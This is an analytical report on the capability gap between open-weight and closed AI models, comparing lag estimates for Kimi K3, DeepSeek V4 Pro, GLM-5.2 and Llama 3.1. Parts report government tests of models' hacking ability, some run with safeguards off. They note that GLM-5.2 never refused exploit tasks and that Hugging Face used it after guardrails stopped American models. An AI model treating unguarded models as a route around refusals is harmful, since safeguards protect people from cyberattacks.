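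The claim that the gap has narrowed keeps returning because the gap follows a cycle. A strong open-weight release cuts the time lag and usually the score gap. The lag then grows until the next such release, and the score gap widens again as soon as a closed developer releases a better model. In April 2026, Kimi K2.6 cut the gap on the Intelligence Index to 3 points. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which brought the gap back to 6. Mozilla likewise describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

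An analyst who chooses the dates can therefore find almost any trend. Raschka's series alone supports all of these:

| Start | End | Change in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1's release, 71 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, 64 days | 7 days shorter |
| Llama 3.1's release, 71 days | 3 December 2026, 93 days | 22 days longer |
| R1's release, 130 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, 64 days | 66 days shorter |
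| R1's release, 130 days | 3 December 2026, 93 days | 37 days shorter |

The second and fourth rows make open-weight models look worse than they should, because they compare a release day, when the lag is at its lowest, with a day one month into the next wait between releases. The first and third rows are fairer because they compare only release days, but the answer still depends on whether the series begins with Llama 3.1 or R1. Averaging over whole release cycles would avoid both problems. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 comes closest to this because it averages over every day, but it covers only five months.

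Closed developers have also been releasing models more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the leading ones released a new model every 213 days on average in the early scaling era and every 120 days in the reasoning era. In the agentic era, OpenAI and Anthropic have released one every 51 days. A score gap measured on the day an open model is released is now likely to be out of date within weeks.

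### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. On 18 July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Its main claim was that K3 had cut the lag of the best Chinese models from six to eight months, the conventional wisdom, to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

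Shen's article supports this with the Intelligence Index, where K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and below only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* relies instead on Arena, where users had ranked K3 first for building web pages and above Opus 4.8 for text.

The gap on the Intelligence Index was several weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that K3 scored between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Fable 5, which was 37 days older. This put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

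But Axios concluded that the gap had suddenly collapsed by comparing two different measures, K3's rankings and CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind. On the Intelligence Index, V4 Pro had been only 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. By Bulatov's rule, K3 was 1.2 months behind Fable 5 when Moonshot announced the model and would be 1.6 months behind when the weights were due. Measured consistently, K3 shortened the lag by about two months at most.

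Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six. He based this partly on a preliminary, unofficial ECI score that put K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, exactly on the trend for Chinese models. He said this would put K3 about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Opus 4.6, however, was then only a little over five months old. He also thought K3 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, so the gap had to be more than three months. This argument depends on counting a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

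Mowshowitz's other reasons concern the tests. Moonshot ran every K3 benchmark at maximum effort, which typically used far more tokens than similar tests of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. He expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and most of the early users he quotes agreed. One said K3 got 70 to 90% of the way to what he wanted. Access was so poor in the first days that few people had tried K3 properly, so Mowshowitz gave his estimate a wider margin of error than usual. He also cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who used the quality of K3's initial training to estimate a lag of about eight months. Mowshowitz thought K3's later training was closer to the frontier.

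*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* tests the disagreement more directly by applying the same method to both indexes.

| Measure | Lag behind the nearest closed models | Lag between fitted trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The ECI score of 155.5 was provisional, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. The article prefers it to the Intelligence Index because agentic tasks and short coding problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58% of that index. On FrontierMath, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's own results are similarly skewed towards K3's strengths. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, but the 35 included no tests of hacking, very long texts or advanced mathematics.

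Lambert's estimate falls between the two camps. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he says the gap had shrunk from a debated 6 to 9 months to roughly 3 to 5, the closest open-weight models had come since R1. He considers K3 a more solid achievement than R1 because Moonshot improved everything that goes into a model, from data to architecture, while DeepSeek had switched to reasoning models faster than most American companies.

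Later evidence mostly supports the middle of the range. Raschka calculated a gap of 95 days for K3, counting from GPT-5.5's release on 23 April to the date Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 outscored even Fable 5 on their four agentic tests, but K3 was far behind the leading closed models in a joint British and American test of its hacking ability.

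On the Progress Index, the first open-weight model to beat Fable 5, the frontier model that July, seems to have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, almost five months after Fable 5 came out on 9 June and nearly four months after announcing K3. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* had projected from the ECI that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which it rated about level with Fable 5. That forecast was for a different index, so K3.1 Pro's result doesn't refute it, but the contrast shows how much the forward-looking lag depends on the measure.

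### How open-weight developers keep up

Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese and have far less computing power than their American rivals. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. He asks whether smaller developers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage by using their computing more efficiently. A more efficient technique narrows the gap only if it helps smaller developers more than large ones.

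He thinks better research of their own is unlikely to be enough. DeepSeek has produced notable new methods, but testing ideas takes a lot of computing, and the largest companies can pay for the most sought-after researchers. The biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

Copying is easier than inventing, and Lambert thinks this explains much of the Chinese companies' efficiency, since American developers spend heavily on finding the next big step and the others can follow. There is good evidence that copying can be fast. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less computing power. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But Ho doubts that copying offsets a tenfold disadvantage.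 A new training run might take three months, during which the frontier moves on, and large companies can copy open-weight developers too. Even with copying, MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

The explanation with the most experimental support is training on a stronger model's outputs, which developers loosely call distillation. DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on R1's answers. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3% on the mathematics test MATH, close to R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, where R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the computing needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score at least a hundredfold.

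The MATH result alone would therefore exaggerate the benefit of distillation. From a wider range of tests, Ho tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the computing needed by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. If the factor were four, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing would still be at a disadvantage of 2.5 to 1.

There is also evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but none of it shows how much they gain. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event noted that all three leading American developers and the White House have accused Chinese companies of distillation on a massive scale. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, when about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Kimi K3 sometimes calls itself Claude, in about one reply in ten by one user's count. That suggests its training data contained text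 from Claude, but some of that text could have come from public websites.

Opinions differ on how much distillation has helped. In February Lambert thought it probably explained much of the catch-up. He expected it to matter less as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. By July he thought it had contributed little to K3. Mowshowitz considers it clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it.

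He passes on one suggestion that could be tested. Fable 5 refuses many hacking tasks, so a model trained on its answers should be weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding. K3's results fit this pattern, but Moonshot could have gotten the same results by leaving hacking tasks out of the training data, as one user believes Z.ai did with GLM-5.2.

Training aimed at popular tests would make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* provides the best evidence of this, reporting a lag almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, although hosting problems and differences in subject may explain some of the difference. In *Import AI 465*, Clark sees signs that Moonshot's K3 was tuned to benchmarks at the expense of general ability, but he offers this as an impression, and he co-founded Anthropic, a Moonshot competitor. Lambert also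 finds public tests easier to overfit, but he expects open-weight models to stay close in coding ability because developers have plenty of public code to train on and a computer can check the answers.

Closed developers may have helped narrow the gap by holding models back. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that K3 seemed to catch up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models they had not yet released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a week after K3's announcement, but it scored only one point higher than Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that longer safety testing explains the faster catch-up of recent years. OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. Even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, Fable 5 came out only 114 days later.

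Computing power remains the most plausible limit. Ho tentatively attributed the fairly constant gap in ability to a fairly constant gap in computing power, and thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Kimi K3 partly supports this, because much of its improvement came from its larger size. Mowshowitz expected it would be a while before Moonshot could make another such jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced three months later, has the same total of 2.8 trillion parameters. But according to EconoTimes, it uses 104 billion of them for each token, about twice Mowshowitz's estimate for K3, so an answer of the same length takes roughly twice as much computing.

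## Why estimates for the same model disagree

Several groups have estimated how far the same open-weight models were behind closed models at release. The models and release dates are the same, so the disagreements must come from how the groups measured the gap.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. Estimates of its lag run from about 2 months to about 8.

| Tests | Closed model it matched | Release date | Lag |
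|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI read them | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 5 February and 5 March 2026 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index 4.1, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | none (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 29 September 2025 | about 7 months or more |
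| CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | about 8 months |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Independent estimates of its lag run from 3.4 months to almost 7.

| Tests | Closed model it matched | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 16 April and 28 May 2026 | 0.6 to 2 months |
| Intelligence Index 4.1, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
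| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, four subjects | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | almost 7 months |

Lags at release compare each model with the frontier on its own release date, so they can't be used to rank models that came out at different times. This is why the tables seem to disagree about whether V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier. GLM-5.2 has the shorter lag in both institutes' tests, while V4 Pro has the shorter lag on the Intelligence Index, even though GLM-5.2 scored higher on that index, with 51 points to V4 Pro's 44. V4 Pro's lag on the index was 2.2 months at release, but it had grown to 3.9 months by the time GLM-5.2 came out with a lag of 3.4.

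The estimates of 2.2 and 8 months for V4 Pro differ for at least two reasons. One is that the analysts count from different dates. CAISI counts from the release of GPT-5, which V4 Pro roughly equalled. Bulatov, who made the Intelligence Index estimate, counts from the release of the first closed model to score at least as high as V4 Pro. CAISI's method gives a longer lag even when the scores are identical, because it includes the time GPT-5 spent in the lead.

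If no closed model clearly passed V4 Pro on CAISI's tests until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, counting the gap from that day would give 5.2 months instead of 8.5. About half of the difference between the two estimates would come from the choice of start date and half from the tests. The tests may account for more than that, because CAISI's fitted trend lines, which don't depend on a single match, also gave about eight months.

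Bulatov's and CAISI's scores contradict each other on whether V4 Pro outperforms Opus 4.6. In Bulatov's data, no closed model older than Sonnet 4.6 scored as high as V4 Pro. Opus 4.6 came out 12 days before Sonnet 4.6, so it must have scored lower than V4 Pro, unless the data omitted it. In CAISI's results, Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, seven times the margin of error on V4 Pro's rating.

### Llama 3.1 405B

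Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, and the estimates of its lag run from nothing to almost 17 months.

| Estimate | Closed model it matched | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues, four tests | GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | almost 17 months |
| Epoch AI's 2024 report, in TIME | first version of GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | about 16 months |
| WeirdML, in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* | GPT-4 | March 2023 | more than a year |
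| Progress Index, Raschka | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 33 days |
| ECI, Epoch AI in October 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | none |

The ECI supports Raschka's match between Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives both models a score of 128 and ranks Llama second among the 67 models in its data at the time.

The 16-month and 71-day estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's 2024 report, which gives the 16 months, measured how long people had to wait for a downloadable model as good as the first GPT-4 (126 points on the ECI). Raschka's 71 days measures how recently closed models had reached Llama's level, which was higher than the first GPT-4's.

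The two figures differ by 14 months, mostly because GPT-4 led for unusually long. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. If Llama had only just matched GPT-4, counting from the day another closed model overtook GPT-4 would give a lag of a little over four months. The other two months or so arise because, on the Progress Index, Llama also beat the closed models that led between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

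An open model's lag can be counted from the start or the end of the lead held by the closed model it matched, but the choice now makes much less difference. The second-longest lead on the ECI, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

Two estimates can also agree on how far a model lags but disagree about how capable it is. Cloutier and colleagues and Epoch AI's 2024 report both put Llama more than 16 months behind. According to one, Llama had passed GPT-3.5 Turbo, while according to the other it had matched the much stronger GPT-4. The lags agree only because both GPT models came out in the same month.

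The last two rows of the table have the opposite problem, because they list the same closed model but different lags. On GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly better than Llama, so the lag runs from Claude's release. On the ECI, Epoch AI counted the two as level. Claude was still the best closed model that day, so the lag was zero.

### The causes and their sizes

The table gives one example of each cause, in months. The last three rows concern which models and dates an analyst compares.

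| Cause | Example | Shorter lag | Longer lag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | V4 Pro on DeepSeek's tests and on CAISI's | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Length of tasks | GLM-5.2 on AISI's short tasks and its simulated network | 4.3 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| Matching rule | best open-weight model in early 2026, by Epoch AI's lenient and strict rules | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Dating the match | Llama 3.1 405B, from the end and the start of GPT-4's lead | 4 | 16 | 12 |
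| Averaging | V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index, at release and averaged until GLM-5.2 came out | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Day of counting | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, at release and on 3 December 2026 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Access or country | ECI averages, open against closed and Chinese against American | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Restricted models | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Claude Fable 5 and from Mythos Preview | 4.9 | 6.9 | 2 |
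| Launch or weights | Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

For recent models, estimates disagree mostly because they rely on different tests. CAISI interpreted both sets of V4 Pro's results and measured the gap from the release of the matched closed model each time, so differences in matching or dating don't explain the six-month difference between the two estimates. But DeepSeek ran one set of tests itself, and its settings may explain part of the difference.

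The estimates for Kimi K3 also depended heavily on the test. On the day Moonshot launched it, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Sol was then a week old, so the tie suggests a gap of about a week, whereas K3's preliminary ECI score put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

Mixing scores from different testers adds another error. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close* (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models and benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval: 3.5 to 6.6 points).

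A 5-point error in a score shifts the estimated lag more when closed models are improving slowly on the test. In CAISI's results, GPT-5 scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later, scored 95.5%. That is about one point a month, so a 5-point error would shift the lag by about five months. On SWE-bench Verified, where the same two models scored 63% and 81%, the same error would shift the lag by a little over two months.

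Over-reporting largely cancels out if developers supply the scores for both open and closed models. SPAR Research found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers in how much they over-reported. Some developers may still train harder for popular benchmarks, but this wouldn't show up as over-reporting because it would raise independent scores as well.

Testers also have to decide what to hold equal. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens per task, although token prices vary widely between models. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. For the same money, V4 Pro could make about 45 attempts for each Opus 4.5 attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 45 would succeed 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and extra attempts help only if someone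 can tell which one worked, as is often possible in hacking. Still, on an equal budget, V4 Pro's lag on such tasks could be well under five months.

Estimates based on the same company's scores can still differ because they match models by different rules. Bulatov looked for the first model that scored at or above V4 Pro, and found Sonnet 4.6. In a talk about the Intelligence Index, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a speaker from Artificial Analysis described V4 Pro as comparable to Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which it had roughly equalled. Those models were 4.4 to 5 months old when V4 Pro came out, about twice the age of Sonnet 4.6. The speaker's comparison is reasonable, since V4 Pro had scored one point more than GPT-5.2 on version 4.0 of the index.

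The name of the matched model can refer to more than one version. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.0 on the ECI and the June 2023 version scores 121.8. At the pace before reasoning models, a 4-point difference corresponds to about eight months of progress. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the real difference may be smaller.

Averaging usually adds less. While one open-weight model holds the lead, its average lag is

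average lag = lag at release + half the time until the next record-setting open release

V4 Pro led open-weight models on the Intelligence Index for 53 days, so averaging the lag over that period adds 26 or 27 days to the 2.2 months. An estimate for a single day can differ from the average by much more than that. Under Epoch AI's strict rule, for example, the lag fell by more than three months in one day when Kimi K2.6 came out.

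These effects can all shift an estimate in the same direction, though they don't simply add up. Bulatov measures on release day and counts from the first closed model to reach the same level, both of which shorten the lag. CAISI counts from the release of an older closed model and includes tests that DeepSeek had not reported, which lengthens the lag.

### Countries and access

CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 Pro measures the gap between American and Chinese models. CAISI's chart compares the best publicly released models from each country, whether open-weight or closed.

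On the ECI, the gap is about four months longer when Chinese models are compared with American ones than when open-weight models are compared with closed ones. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, while open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 3 months up to October 2025. Meta made many of the best open-weight models before mid-2024, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. The periods also differ slightly, and the matching rules may too, so changing the groups could account for somewhat more or less than four months.

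The best Chinese model is sometimes closed. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus, released on 31 March, scores 149.1, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January, scores 148.2. The frontier usually advances by that much in about three weeks. The best Chinese model on Arena in March was also closed.

American open-weight models trail the Chinese ones, so excluding Chinese models widens the estimated gap. For 3 December 2026, Raschka counted a lag of three months with Chinese models included and almost six months for a company that can't use them. Artificial Analysis publishes separate charts comparing countries, open-weight models by country, and open-weight models with closed ones.

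Estimates of the gap between countries also vary by method. SPAR Research put the American lead over China in March 2026 at 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method used.

### Closed models with restricted access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Studies differ on whether they count it as part of the closed frontier. Raschka considers only publicly available closed models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. CAISI described its May comparison as covering publicly released models, but its July results for GLM-5.2 include Mythos Preview.

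Including a restricted model in the comparison can greatly increase the score gap. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and the restricted Mythos Preview at 57.2%. GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the table, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview. Its time lag is the same in both comparisons, because the lag is measured from an older model that GLM-5.2 matches.

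The time lag changes once an open-weight model catches up. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, seems to have been the first open-weight model to beat Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* rated Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview. If that is right, the wait for an open-weight model of this ability could be measured from at least three starting points.

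| Start | Date | Wait until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic finishes training Mythos (assumed) | mid-February 2026 | 8.6 months |
| Selected organisations get Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 6.9 months |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 9 June 2026 | 4.9 months |

Cloutier and colleagues assumed the date in the first row for their own calculation. For GPT-4, the time between the end of training and release was longer, at 218 days. Measuring from the end of training would increase Llama 3.1 405B's lag from 16 months to more than 23.

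Closed models can also be more capable in a test than in ordinary use. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. That is the right way to measure what the models can do, but the results overstate what most users can get from them. The open-weight GLM-5.2 never refused in CAISI's test of 10 ExploitBench tasks. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after guardrails stopped leading American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

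### Launch dates and weight releases

Customers can often use an open-weight model through its developer's service before anyone can download it. UK AISI and CAISI give 16 July 2026 as Kimi K3's release date and 27 July as the deadline for releasing its weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August before its weights were public, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

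Even a short delay in releasing a model's weights can noticeably change the estimated lag, because the lags are also short. Kimi K3.1 Pro was in use by 23 October, 52 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the model it matched. Raschka counts to the release of the weights on 4 November and gets 64 days, almost a quarter more. The score gap can change far more. On 27 October, before the weights were out, the gap on version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index was 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as open-weight and 26 if it did not.

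The launch date matters to someone who only wants to use the model through Moonshot's service, but the date the weights were released matters more for security. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Until then, it could monitor users and block them, as a closed developer can.

The size of the gap can also depend on which licences are counted. Epoch AI classifies open-weight models as allowing unrestricted use, restricted use or non-commercial use only. Gap studies generally include all three groups. A business that needs an unrestricted licence would have to exclude Llama 3.1 405B, among others, and might face a longer lag.

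Closed models can also have two dates, and these can be much further apart than the 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the deadline for its weights. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored slightly higher than o3 on the ECI. By then o3 was 9.4 months old counting from its release and 13.2 months counting from its publication, so the choice of date changes the estimated gap by 3.8 months.

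### What a published figure needs to state

Readers can compare two estimates of the gap only if each one states:

- the open-weight model and its closed match, with the version and date of each
- whether the open-weight model's date is that of its launch or its weights
- which tests the estimate uses, who ran them, and with what budget and safeguards
- the matching rule, and whether the lag runs from the release of a closed model that the open-weight one equals or of the first one that beats it
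- whether the figure describes the release day, a later day or an average over a period
- whether the groups are open-weight and closed models or two countries, and whether restricted models count
- the margin of error
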